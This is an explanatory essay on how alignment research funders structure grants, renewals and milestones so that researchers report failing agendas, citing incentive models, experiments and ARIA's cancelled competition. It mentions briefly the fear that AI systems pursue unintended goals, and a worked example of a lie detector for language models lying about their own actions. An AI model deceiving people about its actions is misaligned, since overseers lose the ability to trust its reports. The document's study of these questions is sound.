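# How Funders Can Reward Alignment Researchers for Changing Their Research Agendas

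## What funders, grants and changes of agenda look like in alignment research

AI alignment research is the study of how to build and deploy AI systems that do what people intend, avoid harmful side effects and remain under human control. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives a similar definition in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* describes the fear that motivates the field, which is that a capable system might pursue goals nobody gave it and harm people in the process. AI companies employ many alignment researchers, but those in universities, in nonprofits or working independently depend heavily on grants.

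When a grant runs out, the funder has to decide whether to renew it. A researcher whose work is going badly usually knows before anyone else, because her experiments keep failing or she can't complete a proof. Her next grant depends on what the funder believes, so disclosing the trouble may give the funder a reason to turn her down, but if she keeps quiet, the funder may go on paying for a plan she no longer believes in.

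### Agendas, and how they go wrong

A research agenda is a connected set of questions and methods that a researcher or group pursues over several years because they believe it will help make AI systems safe. Three projects funded by UK AISI illustrate the range. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language people can read. Economists at Yale and MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to the rules around deployed AI. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what sort of model it produces.

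A stalled agenda has stopped producing the progress its authors or funders expected. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment nonprofit, reached that point in 2020 with the main line of research it had begun in 2017. An overtaken agenda has lost its value because AI systems or the field changed, whatever the quality of the work. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) describes how the agency, a British government funder of ambitious research, called off a competition for a team to develop specialised AI because it expected general models to acquire many of the same abilities soon. An agenda can be overtaken even while it is delivering everything it promised on schedule.

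A pivot is a deliberate move from one agenda to another, or to a different kind of work. Some pivots succeed, as Neuronpedia's did. It began as a concept for a game and received its first funding, $2,500, in July 2023. It then became a set of open-source tools for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, and later won money from at least four other funders. This account comes from Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, a fundraising appeal that picks out the funder's best results, so it shows that a pivot can succeed but not how often pivots do.

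People also disagree about which agendas have stalled. Manifund counts interpretability tools among its proudest results. But Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety lab Redwood Research, judged that mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to reverse-engineer networks in detail) had probably been bad for the field overall, because of what its researchers could have done instead. He was replying to Braun (2026) in *Dan Braun's Shortform*. Funders will therefore disagree about whether a researcher who leaves that agenda is showing good judgment or a lack of commitment.

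### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder in the field. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* attributes the name change to its growing work with other donors. Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that they are on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. One grant of $160 million, to a new alignment organisation called Resolution, exceeds what most other funders in the field give in a year. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a public digest whose figures are often best guesses, ranks the adviser Longview Philanthropy second for 2025, at $60 million.

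The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises Jaan Tallinn's giving. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funds AI work and other causes through it, and the fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in total in 2026. A panel of evaluators reads the applications, and a round takes six to eight months. The fund tells earlier recipients to apply again and warns them that the evaluators change from round to round, so past support doesn't guarantee more. A researcher working alone must also find a fiscal sponsor, a charity that agrees to receive the money on their behalf.

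For years the Long-Term Future Fund was a more obvious place for such researchers to apply. By the count of EA Funds, its parent organisation, it made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million in total, or a little over $40,000 each on average. It closed in the summer of 2026. *Closing the LTFF* explains that its part-time managers thought they had more valuable things to do, and that the unusual grants they liked best, including some to individuals, caused legal trouble out of proportion to their size. The old managers were to direct up to three-quarters of the remaining money, mainly through *Lightcone Commons*, a new platform on which paid evaluators recommend grants to several donors at once. The rest is seed money for a successor, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, which typically gives $10,000 to $150,000, takes applications at any time and accepts individuals.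 Its founders call its money "tolerant of failure" and expect most of their grants to achieve little or nothing.

Manifund, an online platform where grants are public, gives budgets to individuals called "regrantors", who choose the recipients themselves. Thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, and Manifund was raising money in 2026 to do it again. Starting budgets are around $100,000. Many of the regrantors Manifund values most have been employees of AI labs, who may know an applicant's field first-hand.

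Governments also fund alignment research. UK AISI runs the Alignment Project, which draws on public, corporate and philanthropic money, including $7.5 million announced in OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. The first round received more than 800 applications, from which reviewers shortlisted 101 and funded 60, for about £27 million, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The programme has since stopped taking applications, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says that a similar one is unlikely in 2026, though other academic grants should follow. Recipients from the first round therefore cannot count on a second one when their money ends. ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has committed £59 million to a single programme. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has moved towards mathematical tools for proving software correct, and towards cybersecurity,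 with £22 million for eight new projects.

Funding is plentiful at the moment, which ought to make it less risky for researchers to be candid, since those who disappoint one funder can try another. But the funding may not last. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of the wealth of funders such as Tallinn and Moskovitz depends on AI, so that a crash in the value of AI companies would also shrink safety budgets.

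### From first conversation to renewal

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* is the fullest public account of how a grant works from start to finish. The details differ among its funds, but the outline is clear enough to follow an imaginary researcher through the process.

An investigator on the funder's staff hears about a researcher's work, talks to her and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they are interested, an investigation follows, which usually lasts one to three months and takes about twenty hours of the researcher's time. The investigator asks what challenges she expects and how she would meet them. This is her first chance to say that the plan might fail. Saying so does her little harm, because nothing has failed yet and naming a risk can make her look competent.

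The investigator then argues the case to the people who approve grants. Historically, more than 99.5% of the grants they have approved, subject to legal checks, have gone through. In most of the exceptions, the applicants themselves asked to cancel or postpone, sometimes because they had decided to do something else. So researchers do occasionally abandon an approved plan, at least before they have hired anyone to carry it out.

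Once work begins, Coefficient Giving by default asks for no formal written reports, though the law requires brief ones for some grants, including many to individuals. The grant investigator checks in by phone or with a form, commonly every six months, to ask about progress and challenges. Some small grants have no check-ins. For the others, the check-in is the natural time for a grantee to admit that the idea is not working.

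The same conversation also informs the decision about her next grant. Davis (2018), in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*, wrote for Open Philanthropy that what staff learn in check-ins about a grant's results is central to their thinking on whether to renew it, and for how much. A grantee who knows this has to treat each check-in as part of her next application.

As a grant's end date approaches, the funder investigates whether to renew it, meaning to make a further grant to the same researcher or group, and concentrates on what has happened since the last investigation. Under the procedure that Davis described, investigators return to the questions they raised at the start, score their own predictions and ask whether the strategy needs revising. This gives researchers a chance to be honest about changing their agenda. The material grantees must submit gives them less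 room to do so, judging by Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*, which covers a different team from the one that handles AI. Grantees submit a budget, the top accomplishments of the current period with evidence of progress towards the agreed goals, and a list of new goals, but there is no section for what went wrong. The team's standard grant lasts two years, and the renewal investigation should start at least three months before the end, which leaves time for about three check-ins first. A researcher who lost faith in their agenda in month four could get through all of those check-ins without saying so and still be writing up accomplishments in month twenty-one.

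Open Philanthropy did not want to punish bad luck. Davis presented the policy as part of hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few succeed greatly. On that view, if a grant had a 50% chance of working and fails, the failure need not change anyone's mind about how to give. But a researcher whose grant fails still worries about getting the next one, and the post's examples, all from outside AI, are not very reassuring. A programme to bring Haitian farmers to seasonal jobs in the United States placed 58 people against a goal of 150, and the funder declined to renew, largely because of what it had learned about demand and visas. Two of the farms later secured 59 visas without the grant, and Davis acknowledged that the decision may have been premature. Three other groups, whose check-ins had produced no major news, good or bad, all got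 renewals. Four hand-picked cases prove very little, but a grantee reading them could reasonably conclude that an unclear result is safer than a clear failure.

Changing agendas is easy when a funder's evaluators change. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, a researcher can then apply with a new agenda to people who may never have backed her old one. But the new evaluators are also unlikely to give her credit for having been frank with the previous ones.

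### Four histories behind a disappointing grant

When a team applies for renewal and its old agenda has clearly produced little, several different things could have happened, and they look much alike on paper. For example, a team might have a plan like the Stanford one, to make AI training more predictable with a new algorithm.

Perhaps the work was sound but the hypothesis was false. In that case, the team ran the right tests at a meaningful scale and found that predictable training did not help steer models towards safe behaviour.

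A project can also fail because the work is poor. The team makes errors, or never runs the test that could show whether the idea is any good. After two years nobody knows, which is a worse result than knowing the idea is bad.

The agenda may have been good but become outdated because AI developers changed how they train models while the team was working. In that case, the team's findings are correct but apply to systems nobody builds any more.

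The last possibility is that the team is following fashion. This concerns the team's motives for taking up or leaving an agenda, and the work itself can still be competent. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP*, the guide to its 2025 call for technical proposals, listed 21 research areas, with a star beside the funder's favourites and a dagger beside those that would face a high bar. Applicants need this information, but a team can also use it to drop a daggered area and take up a starred one just because the funder prefers it. On an application form, that move is hard to tell from a pivot forced by a failed experiment.

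A funder choosing whom to support next wants to know how well the next piece of work will go. A false hypothesis is little evidence of that if the bet was reasonable when the team made it, and so is a change in the technology that few people foresaw. If funders penalise either, researchers will choose safer questions or hide bad news. Braun thinks job and funding incentives already push people away from ambitious problems, although others in the same discussion replied that money for ambitious work exists and that a higher bar for it is fair. Poor work is stronger evidence, because researchers who are careless on one agenda tend to be careless on the next.

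When researchers follow fashion, the funder's whole portfolio suffers. OpenAI argues for supporting independent work that would still matter if today's dominant methods fail to scale, and a funder cannot get that work from people who go wherever the money is. A bonus for every change of direction would make the problem worse, because researchers who follow fashion change direction most often and would collect the most bonuses.

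These categories overlap in practice. An idea that proved wrong may also have been foolish to pursue. Shlegeris objected that Braun's praise for ambitious failures covered every ambitious direction, when he wanted to thank only those who had pursued something worth trying on the evidence of the time. Being overtaken is sometimes foreseeable too. By late 2025, the director of ARIA's programme could point to four or five successive frontier models that had beaten his expectations, and a team that ignored such a run would have judged badly. Being overtaken is also the most flattering explanation available, so anyone with thin results has a reason to claim it when AI is progressing very fast.

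Funders have few independent ways of checking. Much of the field's research is published outside journals, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes, so there is often no referee's report to consult. Staff are also short of time. Coefficient Giving calls this its main constraint, and it has shortened its investigations and cut the usual sign-off to one person besides the investigator. A reader commenting on *When is AI safety research harmful* argued that work is hard to stop once people draw a salary for it, especially when outsiders cannot evaluate it. The evidence that would distinguish the four histories, such as the date the team first doubted its idea or the runs it chose not to write up, is mostly in the team's own notes.

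## How the terms of a grant affect whether researchers report a failing agenda

Whether a researcher admits that her agenda is failing depends partly on what she expects to lose by admitting it. Economists have studied the same problem inside companies, where a project manager may know that a product won't work long before the board does, and some of their results apply to grants.

### What it takes to make honesty pay

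Suppose a researcher's grant is about to end, and she knows whether her agenda is sound or failing but the funder doesn't. A renewal is worth W dollars to her, which can be much less than the size of the grant because some of the money goes on computers and colleagues, and because she may have other ways to earn a living. The funder renews her grant with probability g if her agenda is sound, and with probability b if it is failing and she hides this. If she admits failure and stops, she has a probability r of winning funding for something new, which for simplicity is also worth W. The funder also pays her T dollars for stopping, perhaps as a last grant to wind down or as support while she moves to other work.

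A researcher on a failing agenda will stop only if stopping is worth at least as much to her as concealment:

T + rW ≥ bW

But a researcher whose agenda is sound could also declare it a failure and take the money. To keep her at work, the funder needs

T + rW ≤ gW

Together, the two conditions confine the payment to a range: (b − r)W ≤ T ≤ (g − r)W.

Suppose W is $100,000, b is 0.6, g is 0.9 and r is 0.2. A researcher who conceals a failing agenda then expects $60,000, while one who admits the failure expects only $20,000 in new funding, so T must be at least $40,000. A researcher with a sound agenda expects $90,000 from continuing, and a T above $70,000 would tempt her to abandon good work. Any T between $40,000 and $70,000 satisfies both conditions.

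The funder can get the same result without paying anyone to stop. With T at zero, the conditions reduce to b ≤ r ≤ g, so a chance of new funding between 0.6 and 0.9 is enough. But researchers have to believe in that chance. If they have watched other people admit failure and then lose their funding, they will put r near 0.2 whatever the funder promises on its website. A believable r has an advantage over cash because the same range works however much renewal is worth to the researcher. With the other numbers unchanged, someone for whom renewal is worth $50,000 needs a payment of $20,000 to $35,000, and someone for whom it is worth $200,000 needs $80,000 to $140,000, so no flat sum works for both.

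A researcher who stops halfway through a grant may also give up the remaining salary. If $60,000 is left, both limits on T rise by that amount, unless the funder lets her keep the money and spend it on something else.

The width of the range is (g − b)W, or $30,000 in the example, so it depends on how well the funder can tell sound work from failing work. If the funder cannot tell them apart, b equals g and the range shrinks to a single point, which is $70,000 when both are 0.9. Neither researcher stops if the funder pays less than that, and both stop if it pays more. At exactly $70,000, both are indifferent between stopping and continuing, so the funder cannot ensure that each makes the right choice.

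In *Below the Surface*, Sobkowicz (2026), a researcher at Poland's National Centre for Nuclear Research, describes asking funding agencies how many of their projects had failed to deliver the promised breakthroughs. The agencies either answered "none" or said that they don't provide such information. He estimates that close to 100% of final reports declare success. He says this is because the researcher, the host institution and the agency all gain from a success, and none of them gains from reporting a failure. This is one scientist's impression, with no dataset behind it. If he is right, a funder cannot use final reports to tell researchers whose projects succeeded from those whose projects failed.

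Better reviewing therefore lowers the smallest adequate payment. If it cut b from 0.6 to 0.3, that payment would fall from $40,000 to $10,000, while the largest safe payment would stay at $70,000.

The conditions can also fail because new funding is too easy to get. Suppose a funder announces a favourite research area, and anyone who moves into it has a 0.95 chance of a grant, while sound work in an unfashionable area has a 0.9 chance of renewal. The upper limit on T is then minus $5,000, so researchers will leave sound agendas even without a payment. The funder would have to make renewal more likely for sound but unfashionable work, or make the favoured area harder to enter.

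### Effort, and the price of an early warning

So far we have assumed that the researcher has no influence over whether her agenda fails. But some agendas fail because the researcher did very little, and from the outside she looks much like someone who took a sensible risk and lost, so a generous T rewards both. Gross and Bergstrom (2024) model this ambiguity in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* and conclude that incentives to work hard clash with incentives to take risks.

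In *Is no news bad news?*, Levitt and Snyder (1997) worked out the best contract for an employer who can see neither a worker's effort nor what she knows. In their model, the employer announces a pay scheme and the worker decides how hard to work. She then learns privately how likely the project is to succeed and reports a figure to the employer, who decides whether to cancel. If the project goes ahead, everyone eventually sees the outcome.

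In this model, the employer does not have to pay extra for honesty as long as the employer does not interfere with the project. The worker's pay depends only on the result, so she has no reason to lie about her prospects. The employer could still respond to bad news without interfering, for instance by licensing another firm's technology as a backup. A funder could likewise start a second team on a different approach and let the first one finish.

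Cancelling a project removes the employer's only evidence of how hard the worker tried, because nobody finds out how the project would have turned out. In the best contract, a worker who says nothing and fails gets the least, one whose warning leads to cancellation gets more, and one who carries on and succeeds gets the most. In the version that Levitt and Snyder solve in full, the bonus for stopping equals the bonus for success multiplied by a cutoff, which is the chance of success below which the project should stop. If success pays $100,000 and the cutoff is 30%, stopping pays $30,000, so a worker who thinks her odds are below 30% does better to stop.

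Their formula also shows how much more the employer must pay to get the warning. Suppose that working carefully costs the worker the equivalent of $10,000. After careless work, every chance of success from zero to 100% is equally likely. After careful work, the likelihood of each chance is proportional to its size, which raises the average chance from one-half to two-thirds. If the employer never cancels, a $60,000 bonus for success is just enough to make her work carefully, and the employer's expected payment is $40,000. If the employer cancels whenever the chance of success is below 30%, the success bonus has to rise to about $77,000, the worker must get about $23,000 for stopping, and the expected payment is about $52,000. With a 50% cutoff, the success bonus is $120,000, the stopping bonus is $60,000, and the expected payment is $85,000.

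This is why Levitt and Snyder find that the employer should let some projects run even though they will probably lose money. She has to commit to this in advance, because she will want to cancel when the bad news arrives. An employer who cannot commit may do better not to ask for early warnings.

One version of the contract looks particularly useful for research funders. The employer sets the three levels of pay and lets the worker decide whether to stop, and the worker then stops at exactly the point the employer would have chosen. Nobody has to check a researcher's doubts about her agenda, which are often too vague for a reviewer to verify. However, Levitt and Snyder had no systematic data to test any of this, and their supporting examples are anecdotal, such as honour codes that punish people less if they come forward.

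### Why a funder might reward early failure

In Levitt and Snyder's model, the worker chooses only how hard to work. Manso's *Motivating Innovation* (2011) also lets her choose what kind of work to do. In each of two periods, she can do nothing, use a conventional method whose odds of success she knows, or try a new method whose odds she has to discover. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but one success with it makes it look better than the conventional method.

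Suppose a worker has two rounds and can choose between two methods in each. The conventional method works 50% of the time. The new one has a 42% chance of working at first, which rises to 70% if it works once. Using the conventional method in both rounds yields one success on average. Trying the new method first, and going back to the conventional one if it fails, yields 0.42 + (0.42 × 0.7) + (0.58 × 0.5) = 1.004 successes. Trying the new method is slightly better because the worker can switch back after a failure. But if her employer pays her for early success, she will choose the conventional method because it is more likely to work in the first round.

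Manso's solution is to pay nothing for success in the first period and to reward success in the second, including success that follows a failure. Someone who recovers from a failure therefore earns more than someone whose early success doesn't last. The best contract also pays for early failure when conventional work is tempting and the new method is so likely to fail at first that a failure is better evidence of having tried it than two successes. In that case, even someone who fails twice can earn more than someone who succeeds and then fails.

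A payment for failure also appeals to people who would rather do nothing, so Manso combines it with a larger reward for lasting success. For a grantmaker, T is therefore risky without a later reward. The employer also has to promise that reward at the start. When the aim is to get people to explore, a series of short contracts always costs more than such a commitment, and in some cases it cannot work at any price. The threat of dismissal after a failure can help or hinder exploration, because it discourages idleness but also pushes people towards the safe method.

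Manso's model only partly applies to concealed failure, because the employer in it sees the first-period failure herself and doesn't need anyone to report it. His argument is about getting people to try uncertain work and drop it when it fails. That is a large part of what a funder wants from a researcher who pivots, but the funder also needs her to report that the agenda is failing.

### The lemonade stand

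Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested these ideas on 379 participants in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. Most of them ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location and the lemonade's price, colour, sugar content and lemon content. In a letter, the previous manager described a decent strategy for the business district and said he had never tried selling anywhere else. The best location was by the school, where almost everything in his recipe was wrong. Participants could adjust the old recipe for small gains, or move and probably lose money while they learned.

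Ederer and Manso randomly assigned people to different pay schemes. Some received a fixed wage of 50 francs a round (100 francs were worth a dollar). Others received half their profits from all 20 rounds, or half their profits from the last ten only, so that early failure did not reduce their pay. Two more groups were also paid on the last ten rounds, but the game ended after ten rounds for anyone who had made less than 800 francs. People whose game ended early got nothing in one of these groups and a "golden parachute" of 250 francs in the other.

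| Pay scheme | Participants | Early choices away from the business district | At the school in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Share of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| Share of late profits only | 47 | 82% | 80% |
| Late profits, with threat of termination | 71 | 47% | 45% |
| Late profits, with threat and parachute | 78 | 59% | 65% |

People who could fail early without penalty explored the most and were twice as likely to end up at the best location as those who earned a share of profits throughout. Even in the first ten rounds, when their results didn't count, they spent more time on their decisions than people on a fixed wage and kept better records. The threat of termination eliminated the benefit. The threshold mattered because people could reach 800 francs without exploring, so the safe way to stay in the game was to follow the old manager's advice.

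The parachute is the closest thing in the experiment to a payment for stopping, but the evidence that it helps is weaker than it appears from the table. The table's last-round figures leave out everyone whose game ended at half-time. When Ederer and Manso included them and compared locations after round ten, the parachute group's lead over the group with nothing to fall back on was no longer statistically significant. The parachute did increase early exploration, but that effect was only just significant.

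To check whether the pay scheme had simply revealed the best strategy, they also showed 70 people two of the contracts and rolled a die to assign one to each person. Of those paid only on late profits, 69% finished at the school, against 39% of those paid on all profits. In a separate game about prospecting for gold, 30 people chose between a mountain with known odds and one that might be rich or worthless. When the uncertain mountain had a 35% chance of being rich, 24 of them tried it first if only the second period counted towards their pay, compared with nine if both periods did. Tolerating early failure was worthwhile for the employer only when the uncertain mountain had a reasonable chance of being rich; when the chance was 5%, the employer earned less that way than by paying for performance throughout.

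The experiment is good evidence that forgiving terms make people more willing to try something new. It did not test whether such terms make people more honest, because the computer recorded every sale in these games and nobody could hide a bad result.

### Howard Hughes investigators and the evidence since

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), the best-known evidence from working scientists, compared biologists supported by two American funders. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and lets its investigators change what they work on. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research funder, gave grants with short review cycles and deliverables fixed in advance, and was unforgiving of failure at renewal.

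Howard Hughes picks outstanding people, so we would learn little about the effect of its terms by simply comparing its investigators with other scientists. Azoulay and colleagues therefore built a control group of similarly accomplished NIH-funded scientists, gave more weight to those whose records made them plausible Howard Hughes appointees, and compared how each group's output changed over time. The Howard Hughes investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate, but also more papers that made little impact, which is what one would expect if they were taking bigger risks. They were also more likely to change the direction of their research.

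The weighting can only correct for differences that appear in the records. If Howard Hughes is good at picking scientists who are about to do something new, its investigators would have changed direction anyway, and comparing past publications would not reveal this. The study also can't isolate which of the terms mattered. Myers and Tham (2023) point out in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* that the Howard Hughes awards were larger as well as longer, and came with fewer constraints. A funder that copied only the tolerance for failure might see a much smaller effect.

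Myers and Tham tried to separate these effects by asking professors at 150 leading American research universities how a hypothetical grant, with its size and length varied at random, would change their research. Longer grants made professors more willing to take on risky projects, but only if they had tenure. Changing a grant's terms by a realistic 15–30% shifted the probability of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. The professors would give up only about $50,000 of a grant to make it last a year longer. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's terms matter more for who applies than for how the winners behave. The grants were hypothetical and varied in size and length rather than in how the funder treated failure, so the result doesn't contradict the lemonade experiment. But it is evidence against the idea that a longer grant is enough to make a researcher without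 job security take more risks.

Veugelers and colleagues (2022) found the opposite pattern of who responds in a study of the European Research Council, according to *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025). Early-career scientists who won the council's grants were more likely to do risky research than those who applied and failed, but there was no such effect for advanced researchers. The two studies may differ because a large grant gives a junior scientist some of the security that tenure gives a professor, while a slightly longer grant doesn't, but neither study tested this.

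The most direct evidence on r and b comes from Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*. They examined renewals of more than 100,000 of the NIH's standard research grants between 1980 and 2015, using four measures of risk, one of which was how far a grant had moved away from the investigator's previous work. Riskier grants had markedly lower renewal rates on all four measures, after controls for the investigator, the institution and the grant, and the penalty was larger for new investigators. Azoulay and Greenblatt could not observe who had privately lost faith in an idea, so they cannot say how many of these changes in direction were honest responses to failure.

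### Where alignment research fits the models badly

The contracts proposed by Manso and by Levitt and Snyder both depend on somebody eventually seeing whether the work succeeded. In the laboratory, the lemonade sellers learned their profits after every round. Biologists have citation counts, which are a crude measure but arrive within a few years. Much alignment research is meant to make future AI systems safe, and if it works, the result may be a disaster that doesn't happen. A funder that promises a reward for long-run success could wait a decade and still not know whether to pay.

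In practice the funder would have to base the payment on something available sooner, such as publications or the opinion of other researchers, and these are noisy. Suppose reviewers can tell a sound agenda from a failing one only 55% of the time, so that g is 0.55 and b is 0.45. With W at $100,000 and r at 0.2, the payment for stopping has to fall between $25,000 and $35,000. The funder would need to know W and r very accurately to hit that range, and it has no obvious way of learning either.

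Letting the researcher decide when to stop also becomes less attractive if the later prize depends on reviewers. It works in Levitt and Snyder's model because she weighs the payment for stopping against her chance of being right. With reviewers, she weighs that payment against her chance of convincing them, so a persuasive researcher will continue with a failing agenda.

Failure is sometimes easier to verify than success. A team may be able to show within months that a training method doesn't change the behaviour it targets, whereas a positive result would have left years of doubt about whether the method works on more capable systems. In such cases, a funder could pay only for evidence of failure that outsiders can check. That would relax the upper limit on T, because a researcher with a sound agenda would have to fabricate a failed experiment to collect the payment. It would do little for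 the many agendas that gradually stall without a decisive test.

Long-term promises are also hard to make in a field whose funders change quickly. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026, so a researcher it had promised to reward in 2028 would now depend on someone else to honour the promise. Manso finds that short contracts are a poor substitute for a long one, which is a problem for researchers living on grants of a year or two.

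The models also assume that the researcher knows how well her project is going. Sobkowicz cites research showing that scientists are too optimistic about what their own projects will achieve, and someone who sincerely expects a breakthrough next year will not admit failure for any payment. On the other hand, the models leave out the researcher's concern for the work itself. Someone who went into alignment because she fears what AI might do has her own reasons not to spend three more years on a useless method. If avoiding that is worth $40,000 to her, then in the original example she will stop without being paid.

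W also differs between researchers. It is small for someone who could easily get a job at an AI company, because she loses little if a funder turns her down, so she can report a failing agenda at little risk. The terms of a grant matter most to people without that option, especially newcomers with no earlier successes to point to.

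## Funding tied to milestones, and who may change them

A funder that commits two years of money at once may not find out until renewal that the agenda has failed. Under milestone-contingent funding, the funder pays in stages and releases each payment only after the researcher has reached a stated result or the funder has reviewed the work. This limits what the funder can lose. The researcher also has to account for her progress every few months, and whether she does so honestly depends a good deal on how the milestones are worded and who may reword them.

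### How a staged grant works

The funder and the grantee first agree on what will count as progress. Some funders keep this process simple. The Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant*, which is typically worth from $10,000 to $300,000 or more, has agreed milestones and brief progress updates. For longer or more expensive projects, the institute may pay in tranches and make later payments depend on progress.

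Under ARIA's *Standard Grant Funding Letter* (2024), the agency reviews the work against the agreed outputs every quarter, taking the researcher's comments into account. It can then let the project continue, raise or cut the funding, redefine the outputs, order remedial work or end the grant.

The timing of payment determines who bears the risk until the money arrives. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, recipients are paid monthly in arrears, after submitting a report based on their milestones. A university would therefore pay its researchers in March, claim the money back in April, and lose it if the claim failed. For one of its programmes, AISI originally planned to pay only at the end of a project, but it switched to monthly payments to ease the strain on smaller organisations.

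The Alignment Project requires monthly reports on milestones, but it reimburses work that the recipient has carried out and paid for, so a month of failed experiments can still be reimbursed in full. Results matter more at the reviews and at the end, when AISI checks the final report to see whether the project achieved all its agreed outcomes. If a team agreed to show that a method works and instead proves that it doesn't, it has missed that outcome.

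### The same project with two sets of milestones

Suppose a team wants to build a lie detector for language models. The detector would read a model's internal activity and flag an answer when that activity contains some sign that the answer is false. A funder offers the team £240,000 over a year, in three payments of £80,000.

In one version of the grant, every milestone requires a positive result. By month four, the detector must distinguish lies from honest answers with 90% accuracy on a test about history and geography. By month eight, it must do the same on a much larger model, and by month twelve the team must release a working tool.

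In month three, the team finds that the detector scores 91% on history and geography, the subjects the team trained it on, but only 54% on lies about the model's own actions, which are the ones that matter for safety. Guessing would score 50%, so the detector has probably learned something about facts rather than about lying.

The team can still collect its first £80,000 by reporting the 91% and leaving out the 54%. It will then spend four months getting the detector to pass the same uninformative test on a larger model, because the next payment depends on it. If it reports the 54%, it gives the funder a good reason to stop, and it may lose the remaining £160,000. The researchers are therefore tied to a plan they know has failed. They are in a similar position to the lemonade sellers whom Ederer and Manso threatened with termination, many of whom stuck to the old manager's recipe.

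Suppose the first milestone is to test whether a detector trained on factual lies also catches lies about the model's own actions. The team must use 500 new test cases and hand over code that the funder can rerun. A score above 80% counts as a yes and below 60% as a no, and the team earns £80,000 either way. The team moves to the larger model if the result is a yes, but after a no it can use the second payment to investigate what the detector learned, or propose a different method.

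The 54% result now earns the team £80,000, and the funder learns in month four that the idea has failed. The payment for a negative result serves the same purpose as the payment for stopping in the previous section, but a team with a working detector would have to fake its data to claim it.

The number of test cases matters because a sloppy test can also produce a negative result. With 500 cases, a score of 54% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the true figure is very probably below 60%. With 20 cases, the margin would be about 22 points, and the detector might be useless or fairly good. A team that ran only 20 cases would have learned very little and should not be paid as if it had answered the question.

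Teams can still game milestones like these by proposing a question whose answer they already know, or one so narrow that neither answer would change anyone's plans. Scores between 60% and 80% would leave the funder and the team arguing over the result. Theoretical work is even harder to fit into this form, because failing to prove a theorem in four months doesn't show that no proof exists. If the funder always ends the project after a no, the team would still lose £160,000 by giving that answer, so it will be tempted to read borderline results generously.

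A good question can also become outdated. If AI companies stop building the kind of model the team is testing, the 500 cases will clearly answer a question that no longer matters, so somebody needs the power to change the milestone.

### ARIA stops an £18 million competition

ARIA used that power on its own plans in 2025. Its Safeguarded AI programme originally had three technical areas. Technical Area 1 would build tools for writing mathematical models of the world and specifications of what counts as safe. Technical Area 2 would adapt powerful AI systems to use those tools to produce solutions, along with evidence that the solutions met the specification. Technical Area 3 would test the results in settings such as energy networks and supply chains.

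ARIA planned to give Technical Area 2 to a single non-profit organisation in the UK, with an award of £18 million, almost a third of the programme's £59 million. It split the competition into two phases to reduce the risk. In April 2025, it offered up to five teams about £1 million in total to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. Each team would have one or two full-time people and could discuss its ideas with the programme director, David Dalrymple, and the scientific director, Yoshua Bengio. ARIA warned the teams that it might fund nobody in the second phase if none of them inspired enough confidence.

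The second phase opened in June, with a deadline of 1 October. ARIA asked for 30 to 50 pages, evidence that other funders would contribute at least £3.6 million if the bid won, and ideally letters from people who had agreed to join. It allowed for changes of direction within the project. Bidders could propose their own milestones and settle them later with ARIA's staff, and ARIA encouraged them to list many research directions because they would want to drop most of them. It also asked bidders how much progress they expected on each technical goal, taking into account how much AI would improve in general.

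ARIA reached its own view on that last point before it chose a winner. In an interview that ARIA published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple recalled telling two colleagues that he would probably select no one. It had not occurred to him that he could abandon the competition so close to the deadline until ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and the chief executive approved the decision on a call.

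His main reason was that leading models had repeatedly beaten his expectations, a pattern that also appeared in measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities. Because general models would probably supply much of what Technical Area 2 was meant to develop, a dedicated team seemed much less valuable.

ARIA's second reason, given in its revised thesis of May 2026, was that it had come to think international consensus on "gatekeepers" was unlikely to arrive in time. The original programme was also meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through these systems, which check its output against mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA moved the £18 million into the tools of Technical Area 1, which are now meant to help large numbers of AI agents produce software and other designs, with proofs that the designs are correct. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration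 was a firewall, mathematically proven secure, to protect infrastructure such as power grids and water systems.

The second reason matters because faster AI progress does not fully explain the cancellation. Bidders had up to ten pages for their technical plans and up to forty for questions about how the new organisation would be governed, financed and secured. Better general-purpose models could make much of the technical work unnecessary, but they would not provide a well-run institution that can be trusted with dangerous capabilities. If ARIA had still thought that gatekeepers would be widely adopted, it would have had a stronger case for creating that institution.

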